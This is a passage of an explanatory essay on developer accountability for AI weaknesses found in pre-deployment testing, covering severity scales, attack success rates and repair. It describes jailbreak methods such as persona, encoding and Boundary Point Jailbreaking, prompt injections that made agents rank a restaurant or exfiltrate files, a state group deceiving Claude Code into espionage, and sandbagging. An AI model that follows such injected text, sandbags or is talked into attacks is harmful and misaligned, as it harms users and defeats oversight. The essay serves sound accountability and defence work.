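# Developer accountability when pre-deployment tests show that an AI system can be deceived or exploited

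## How AI systems are deceived, and what accountability means

Before a company releases an AI system, testers usually try to make it do things that its developer (the organisation that builds the system and decides to release it) meant to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon or handing over a stranger's private data. They often succeed. Developer accountability concerns what the developer must then repair, whom it must tell, whether it may release the system anyway, and who can demand an explanation if somebody later exploits the weakness. The subject draws on computer security, where people have long argued about what to do with known flaws, and on the study of government, where the idea of accountability comes from.

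### Ways of tricking a system

We say an AI system is "deceived" when a person gives it an input that leads it to act in a way its developer tried to prevent. The word doesn't imply that the system has or lacks beliefs.

The best-known trick is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should block. Safeguards are all the measures that limit misuse, including training the model to refuse, filters, limits on access and monitoring. For example, a developer may want a homework assistant to give hints but never finished answers. A pupil jailbreaks it by adding text around the question that gets it to write out the whole solution. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines the term in much the same way, as additional content wrapped around a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Some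 jailbreaks work for only one or a few questions, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of forbidden requests. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, its users had a universal jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", which they could add to almost any request on almost any subject.

In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf) will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Suppose a user asks an agent to pick a restaurant from online reviews, and one owner has slipped an instruction into a review for AI agents to rank his restaurant first. The agent does so, and the user, who asked for nothing improper, may never learn why it chose that restaurant. The user is the victim here, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak, and that changes who has a complaint against the developer.

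Attackers can also lie about who they are and why they are asking. Someone might tell the homework assistant that she is the teacher and needs an answer sheet. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a far more serious case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and persuaded it that the job was defensive testing. The persistence of the activity eventually exposed them, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts and notified affected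 organisations.

That account rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and the company can see only how people use its own models. Still, unlike the homework example, the case shows that the same request can be proper from one person and criminal from another, since real security firms do ask for this kind of help. A filter that inspects only the words of a request has little information to tell the two apart.

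The last kind of trick works even on systems that don't hold conversations. An image classifier, for example, sorts pictures into categories. Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that no person would notice, but the classifier then labels it a toaster. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

### A deceived system and a deceiving one

In the espionage case, the attackers and Claude each gave the other false information. Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made up data, reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic treats this as hallucination, the ordinary tendency of language models to produce confident errors, and it hindered the attackers.

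Researchers worry more about systems that mislead people strategically. One form is sandbagging, where a model underperforms on a test so that testers miss a dangerous ability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, covers models released up to October 2025 and found that some can sandbag when prompted to. The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no explicit reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledged that its monitoring could have missed subtler cases.

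This section covers cases in which a person deceives an AI system. Deception by the system itself raises questions about its aims, which are a separate subject.

### Who tests, and what they get to see

The first attackers are usually the developer's own red team, staff who look for weaknesses before anybody else finds them. Developers also hire outside firms and run bug bounties, which pay independent researchers for reporting flaws. CNAS names two government testers that have also worked with developers before release: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

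Testers' access varies a great deal. A developer can give its own staff access to everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the filters around it and the record of earlier attacks. Outsiders work with what the developer gives them, which may be only the interface that customers will use. Xander Davies, a red-teamer at the UK institute, said in a talk that testers there pose as attackers and try to extract answers that violate the developer's policies (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). His team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. In both cases the testers found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them.

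How much access testers have affects what they find as well as how easily they find it. Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply and turn off the surrounding filters, so a developer learns little from a successful attack under those conditions about what an ordinary customer could do.

Government testers also depend on permission, which proved unreliable in autumn 2026. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official described this as standing policy for every new frontier model. By 12 October,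 Washington had reportedly dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister announced that testing before release would continue. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan, 2026).

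The American arrangements are less transparent. A presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stan reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to such reviews. But the testing framework is voluntary, and the White House had still not published it weeks after finalising it in August 2026 (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

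The testing centre now seems to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

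### Why nobody expects perfect refusals

Developers cannot write a rule for every request that a model should refuse. Instead, they train it on examples of requests to answer and requests to refuse, and the model generalises from these to new requests. As CNAS explains, training only approximates the boundary between the two. Better data improves the approximation, but no model generalises perfectly. People can phrase a request in more ways than any set of examples will cover, so the model will probably answer some version of a forbidden request, and an attacker needs to find only one.

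A developer can move the boundary so that the model refuses more, but then it refuses harmless requests too. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff with its model Claude Fable 5 and deliberately set the safeguards to be cautious. Adding safety classifiers also helps a good deal, because a harmful request then has to get past several systems. However, each classifier has learned its own boundary from examples and has its own gaps.

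Engineers can often close a security hole in conventional software with a small change to the code, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, according to Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress against them. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can yet read a model's internals the way a programmer reads source code, so it is often hard to tell why a particular failure happened. Sinha and colleagues do not think AI is unique in having flaws that lack a general fix. Modern processors have a class of such flaws called Spectre, which the industry manages by patching particular exploits and making attacks harder.

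Davies and his colleagues have found little evidence that models get better at seeing through tricks simply by becoming more capable. He recalls that people expected such improvement when he entered the field. In a public competition that the UK institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in the models' scores on a hard science exam accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Davies grants that there is a slight upward trend and that the exam is a flawed measure of capability. He credits the large improvements to companies that spent money and effort on defence. These figures date from 2025, and newer models might behave differently.

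The UK AI Security Institute reported universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Later results are more mixed. CNAS notes that in January 2026 red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. In July the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded for under $300 each (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). But Anthropic said when it released Fable 5 that the UK institute had already developed a jailbreak for it within hours. Both results can be true, because the testers and their methods differed and the safeguards may have changed between the tests. Withstanding one team's attacks is therefore some evidence of a model's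 robustness, but another team may still succeed.

### Holding a developer to account

If flaws are unavoidable, it makes little sense to blame a developer merely because its system has one. Bovens, a professor of public administration, offers a more useful idea in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union. He complains that people use "accountability" for almost anything good about government, and he defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. According to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, later scholars usually break the relationship into much the same steps and allow that the consequences may be welcome.

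Bovens had public bodies in mind, but his terms apply fairly well to companies. The developer is the actor, and the forum might be a regulator, a court, a parliamentary committee or even a journalist. The developer has to explain its conduct: how hard it looked for weaknesses, what it did about those it found, and why it thought the system was fit to release.

The definition also excludes publishing a system card, the document that developers release with most major models to report their tests, risks and safeguards. Bovens's account treats this as transparency, which a forum needs. It cannot replace a forum, because publishing a document obliges nobody to answer questions about it. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens holds that the mere possibility of consequences separates being called to account from volunteering information, but he does not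 insist that the forum impose them itself. In many countries, for example, an ombudsman has no formal power to punish but can get results by exposing a failure to people who do.

Voluntary testing fits this scheme awkwardly. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but he also requires that the actor not be free to give whatever account it likes. A company that can decline the test seems to have a good deal of that freedom.

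Accountability differs from moral responsibility, which concerns whether somebody deserves praise or blame. An engineer who hides a test result may deserve blame even if nobody ever finds out and no forum exists to judge it. Legal liability is narrower still, covering only exposure to a legal remedy or penalty, such as damages. Under some rules, a company has to pay for harm even if it did nothing blameworthy. A regulator can also demand an explanation from a developer that has broken no law and hurt no one. Courts have the most precise standards of Bovens's forums, but a developer might answer to several others long before a lawsuit.

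The remaining question is what a developer must do once it knows its system can be deceived or exploited. A duty to repair every weakness before release would stop most releases, because determined testers nearly always find another. If developers had no duty to repair anything, there would be little point in testing. A duty that covered only known weaknesses would give developers a reason not to look for them.

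Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class, and each particular way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Everyone in the field knows that no developer can eliminate jailbreaks, so that general knowledge hardly counts against any one company. A report that a specific technique draws a specific kind of dangerous help from a specific model carries more weight, because the developer can reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and often do something about it. The people at risk and the deployers, the organisations that use the model in their own products, don't know about the problem until somebody tells them. Even then, the parties may disagree about how serious it is, as Anthropic and the US government still did over the reported jailbreak when Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026.

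## What a test finding shows and how its severity is graded

The severity of a weakness depends on how easily someone can exploit it and how much harm they can then do. Testers measure ease by the share of attacks that work, the hours an expert needs to find a working attack, or the money an attacker must spend. Harm is harder to measure, and the field has no agreed scale for it, although CNAS and Anthropic both proposed one in the summer of 2026.

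### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so five successes in 50 attempts is a rate of 10%. The rate depends on the attacker's skill, the number of tries and the safeguards in place, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know all three.

A test finding also applies to one configuration of a system rather than to a model in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company releases in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so a request that fails on Fable may work on Mythos without any attack.

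An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try is independent, an attack that works 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

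Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for single and repeated prompt injection attacks, which can be checked against the rates expected if every try had the same, independent chance of success. In these tests, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, and the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks as it runs. With no extra safeguards, and with the model set to reason at length before acting, 17.8% of single tries succeeded. At that rate, Shade would achieve 86% of its goals within ten tries and nearly all of them long before the 200th, but after 200 tries it had achieved only 78.6%. With safeguards on, the single-try rate was 9.7%, which would mean 64% after ten tries, but the measured figure after 200 was 57.1%.

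| Test | One try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, older and weaker attacker, no extra safeguards | 0.29% | 200 | 44% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
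| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The news site The Decoder reported the figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. For that model, the formula is nearly right at ten tries but badly wrong at a hundred.

Evidently the tries are correlated, probably because some goals are much easier than others. At 200 tries, Anthropic counts a goal as achieved if any try succeeded. The percentages it gives are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals and that Shade achieved 11 of them without safeguards and 8 with safeguards. If three goals were impossible and each try at the other 11 had a 23% chance of success, the average success rate per try would be about 18%, close to the measured rate, but the attacker could never achieve more than 11 of the 14 goals, however many times it tried.

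More generally, putting an average rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too high an answer whenever goals differ in difficulty, because the formula is concave: as p rises, it climbs steeply and then flattens out (Jensen's inequality). Shade's ability to learn from its failures should raise its success rate, but the results were still well below the formula's prediction.

A single-try rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. The formula overstates how many goals an attacker will eventually achieve, but a low average can also hide one goal that is easy to achieve. The older attacker succeeded in only 0.29% of single tries and had achieved one of 14 goals after 200 tries. If all the successes came from that goal, each try at it worked about 4% of the time, and an attacker would have an even chance of achieving it within 17 tries. For a deployer whose product exposed that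 goal, the 0.29% average would understate the risk.

The small number of goals adds uncertainty, because one goal more or less moves the result by seven percentage points. If we treat the goals as a random sample, the 57.1% result is compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 79%.

The success of an attack also depends heavily on the product around the model. In programming tasks, Shade's attacks never succeeded against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards. Anthropic also tested browser use in 389 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards or extended reasoning, the attacker succeeded in eleven scenarios. The previous model's safeguards reduced that to one. With Anthropic's newer safeguards, the attacker succeeded in three, but these safeguards raise false alarms about a fifteenth as often in real use, which may well justify the two additional successes.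 Anthropic expects computer-use attacks to succeed less often in reality than in its test, where the scenarios were simple and the attacker had been tuned against Claude.

A change in the test can also shift a result more than a change in the model. The 63% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts became 16.5% in Anthropic's February card, probably on the same Gray Swan benchmark. Between the two results, Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors, and Anthropic stopped counting attacks carried out by the user.

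Newer models resist prompt injection better. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September 2026 system card, also notes better resistance. This is progress, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day gives attackers many chances.

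Outsiders can make such comparisons only if developers publish the numbers. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what the three largest developers had disclosed. Anthropic gave success rates by product, by number of attempts, and with safeguards on and off. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without those breakdowns, and Google said only that Gemini 3 was better than its predecessors. The testing company Promptfoo ran its own attacks on GPT-5.2, and its success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when it used conversations of several turns, an increase that readers couldn't have worked out from OpenAI's system card.

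### Hours and dollars

A success rate for a fixed set of attacks does not measure how hard those attacks were to invent, so testers also report how long skilled people took to find a jailbreak. CNAS cites a case from April 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

Those six hours are a time to success, so they can't be compared directly with the 1,700 hours (and 198,000 attempts) that red-teamers had spent on Anthropic's defences by January without finding a universal jailbreak. The true time to success there could be 1,701 hours or a hundred thousand. The teams also differed in skill and tools. A total of hours spent, such as the 5,000 hours of red-teaming that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, measures the developer's effort, not how hard the model is to break.

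Figures in hours also go out of date as methods improve. Somebody attacking a closed model sees only whether it refuses, not how close the attempt came. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's 1,700-hour result, the British institute got around this with a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker takes a batch of forbidden requests and distorts the text at random until some get through. The share that gets through serves as a score. The attacker then adjusts an added piece of attack text to keep the score high while reducing the distortion, until the attack text gets undistorted requests through by itself.

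Monetary cost is easier to compare across models. For the July 2026 comparison, in which two leading models resisted the attacks and two did not, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 known building blocks for jailbreaks, many from public forums and code repositories. Some contain the forbidden request, for instance presented as a gap to fill in a fictitious technical manual. Others give the model a persona or encode the text so that filters may miss it. The team combined the blocks into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

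They then tested each attack on requests covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in one of these domains, and then on half of 24 others. If it passed both stages, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of those, even if it worked in no other domain.

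| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average spend per jailbreak (random search) | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,000 |

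The average spend is the money the team spent on random attacks on a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The claim that both weaker models could be jailbroken for under $300 uses this measure. The estimates by domain instead assume an attacker who needs only one reliable jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and then tests the promising ones on about a hundred requests. They also give near-identical jailbreaks less weight than separate discoveries. By these estimates, a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs more than $300 in every domain. The models rank in the same order however the team sets its parameters, so the ranking seems more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

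*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the organisation's summary for a general audience, describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every domain. The technical report supports only a weaker claim, that $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand attacks of that kind would work. The bound is the cost of searching for an attack that rare. It applies only to an attacker who draws from the same pool of attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they cost too much to run at that scale. They tested only chat, not agents. Their prices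 are for using the models, and assume that the attacker already has the team's software.

Mistakes in the automated grading probably understate how often attacks succeed against the two weaker models. Human reviewers checked 600 responses and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The miss rate for the stronger models is unknown because the 200 responses checked from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no real successes. The team did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

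Still, the result is useful for accountability because every attack used known techniques, and at least two competitors had defences that stopped them. A developer whose model fails can hardly argue that nobody knows how to do better. Timm and colleagues make the same point with what they call a Minimal Standard. Failing it means that a model's safeguards are behind the best in the industry, although passing does not make the model secure.

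### Anthropic's draft severity scale

None of these measures reflects what the attacker gets, which can be very little. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing a known bug. The categories in between cover work that both criminals and professional defenders do. Fable 5's cautious safeguards also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets answers only to requests in this margin does little damage, but it still counts toward the attack success rate.

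Anthropic outlined a severity scale on 30 June 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, and then published a fuller draft. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Resilient Cyber's security newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

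Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including scanners, public hacking software and other AI models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

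Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.

Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. A single prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, and a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Success rates and expert hours count towards this score. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak that is very awkward to use can still add a great deal to what a hacker can do.

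Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique receives the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0. A jailbreak's grade can therefore go up when somebody posts it online, even though the model hasn't changed.

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic allows the assessor to raise this level but never to lower it. The assessor may raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

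Adding up the four scores is easy, but the sum loses information. A powerful technique that only one research team knows could get the same total as a much weaker one that anybody can copy from a forum, even though the developer has time to fix the first properly and needs to act on the second at once. Anyone responding to a finding would want the four scores as well as the severity level.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. The attacker would have gained something unavailable elsewhere, so the assessor would score the other axes and arrive at a higher level. If somebody tried this with a present-day model, the model would behave the same way, but the capability gain would be zero because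 every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The finding would be CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique.

This seems right for Log4Shell itself, but a careful researcher might demonstrate a jailbreak on an old flaw to avoid exposing a new one. That demonstration alone would score zero, even though the same technique might also reveal unknown flaws. An assessor would need to try the technique on new targets before relying on that score.

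### CNAS's axes and the older scoring systems

CNAS published its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's outline. They overlap a good deal with the draft scale.

| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, including across different subjects |
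| How many people can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Whether it works beyond a single exchange | No separate axis | Depth |

The main omission from Anthropic's draft is depth. CNAS distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question and answer from one that lasts through a conversation, or through a long task that an agent carries out by itself. The British institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked at first only in single exchanges, but within days the testers had extended it to agents' work. This made it more serious, because an attacker who controls an agent for hours can have it do the work instead of just getting some information from one forbidden answer. Anthropic's assessor could account for this difference under capability gain, but the description of that axis doesn't require it.

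CNAS offers no formula for combining its axes. That makes its scheme less precise, though it also avoids the false equivalences of a sum.

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored flaws in conventional software from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS starts from characteristics of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. It gave vendors, security teams and regulators a shared way to describe severity, but it works poorly for AI. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three similar systems to 56 attacks on language models. The scores barely differed between types of attack, which makes them nearly useless for deciding what to fix first.

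Security specialists have grown unhappy with CVSS as a guide to which flaws to fix first, even for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The article cites research that found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal bodies with a decision procedure that considers more of the context.

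The draft jailbreak scale has the same limitation. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could be trivial in the chatbot and disastrous in the agent. A developer can't know every setting in which customers will use its model, so deployers would have to adjust the grade themselves, which most organisations never did with CVSS.

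### Who assigns the grade

A developer that grades findings about its own model has an interest in grading them low. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher sent Anthropic examples from a supposed jailbreak of its model Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, with no meaningful help for an attacker. This reasoning amounts to a capability gain of zero. The conclusion may well be correct, but Anthropic was judging whether its own product had failed.

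The rule against lowering a grade gives only limited protection because it applies after the assessor has added up the scores, and a zero for capability gain ends the process before then. In the dispute that led to the scale, Anthropic had argued that weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. On the scale Anthropic then drafted, the same argument would make the finding CJS-0. Outsiders may want a second opinion even if Anthropic didn't design the scale with that result in mind.

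Resilient Cyber would have an independent body run the severity scale. It prefers OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. (The article's author is a founding member of that project and admits to bias.) CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The CNAS proposal seems stronger, because capability gain depends on a comparison that outsiders can repeat. But it would require a well-staffed testing centre, and CAISI, the American one, has no permanent leader. At the least, a developer could publish its score on each axis and name the tools it used for comparison, so that others could check the scores.

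### A baseline that moves

Measuring harm against existing tools makes sense because defenders also use AI to find flaws. If every scanner can find a particular flaw, a developer that blocks its model from finding it inconveniences defenders and hardly slows attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise notes that capabilities that are advanced today may become common defensive practice.

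The baseline includes other AI models, which keep improving. If each new model, once jailbroken, were only slightly more useful to an attacker than the best tool already available, every jailbreak would receive a low score for capability gain. After several generations, attackers could do far more than at the start, even though each jailbreak had scored low.

If a hacker can get the same help from a competitor's model, jailbreaking a well-defended model adds little, so the finding gets a lower severity grade. Anthropic counts publicly deployed tools towards the baseline, but its draft is unclear about whether a rival model counts if it gives the dangerous answer only after a jailbreak that costs $58. If it does count, one developer's poor safeguards would lower the severity grades of other developers' failures.

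An assessor could guard against this by judging both what the jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time and what it adds to those available on a fixed date, and recording both judgements. The first would help a developer decide how quickly to act. The second would show how much attackers had gained overall, which no developer currently has to track.

### Harms outside the scale

The draft covers only cyber misuse. It leaves out fraud and scams, and it has no way to grade a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon. Anthropic could probably adapt the axes to biology, because the main concern there is also what an attacker gains.

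Prompt injection fits much less well, because the attacker usually wants the victim's data rather than a new ability. VentureBeat describes an example from January 2026, shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a document that looked harmless. When a user put it in a folder the agent could read, Claude sent confidential files to the attacker without needing the user's approval, through an Anthropic web address that the system's restrictions allowed.

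An assessor who applied the draft scale literally might give this attack a capability gain of zero, since Claude taught the attacker nothing about hacking, even though it was a serious failure for the person who lost the files. The scale also has no way to grade the 57.1% of goals that Shade achieved against Opus 4.6 with safeguards on, or a jailbreak that leads a chatbot to give a user dangerous medical advice.

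OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, covers a wider range of problems, including data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and the risks of agents. A severity grade for prompt injection would have to reflect which files, accounts and payments the agent can access, and whether it needs a person's approval to act. The deployer often decides both.

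## Repairing the weakness and testing the repair

After grading a finding, a developer has to repair the weakness and check that the repair works. A language model usually has no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer has to retrain it, add filters, restrict who may use it or limit what it can do. Each of these measures makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

### The repair cycle

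The developer first reproduces the attack. This requires the exact text, settings and system version the tester used, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the filters may have changed since the test. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that the attack doesn't work, since one that succeeds one time in ten will still fail five times in a row about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

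Next the developer tests how far the attack generalises by varying the wording and trying the technique on other forbidden requests, in other subjects and on its other models. It also checks whether the jailbroken model still works well, since some jailbreaks degrade a model's answers so much that they are of little use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the best jailbreak from the company's automated search barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

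The right fix depends on where the attack got through. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the company's defences against biological misuse from May to August 2025. In some cases, dangerous material could enter or leave the product without passing through moderation, so OpenAI corrected the product's configuration. In response to other reports, it changed how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers further.

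Whoever found the weakness should then attack the repaired system. A developer can rerun the reported attack by itself, but the finder knows which variations nearly worked and can look for a way around the repair. In the 2025 tests, the two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models.

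Finally, the developer keeps the attack as a regression test and runs it on every later version, because a newly trained model may not resist attacks that its predecessor resisted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such tests on GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. The tests covered all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Timm and colleagues recommend first turning each jailbreak into a reusable template, so that the test covers many variants of the attack, not just the original wording.

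### Retraining

To retrain a model against an attack, the developer shows it many examples of the attack and rewards it for responding properly. People can't write enough examples, so OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red (*GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when a prompt injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and still finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

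An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that inserts text imitating a model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family. That is a big improvement, but the remaining failure rate may still be considerable for a type of attack that OpenAI had trained against.

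Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But Sol had also been trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so this figure partly measures how well it had learned to resist that particular attacker. OpenAI used a better test for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had not been used to generate training data. Astra refused a high proportion of the prompts, and it also improved on earlier models against a separate set of attackers that adapted over several turns. These results are reasonable evidence that training taught Astra something more general than how to resist known attacks.

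Progress in one domain may not carry over to others. When an expert chose the combinations, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they found about as many or more for the newer model.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

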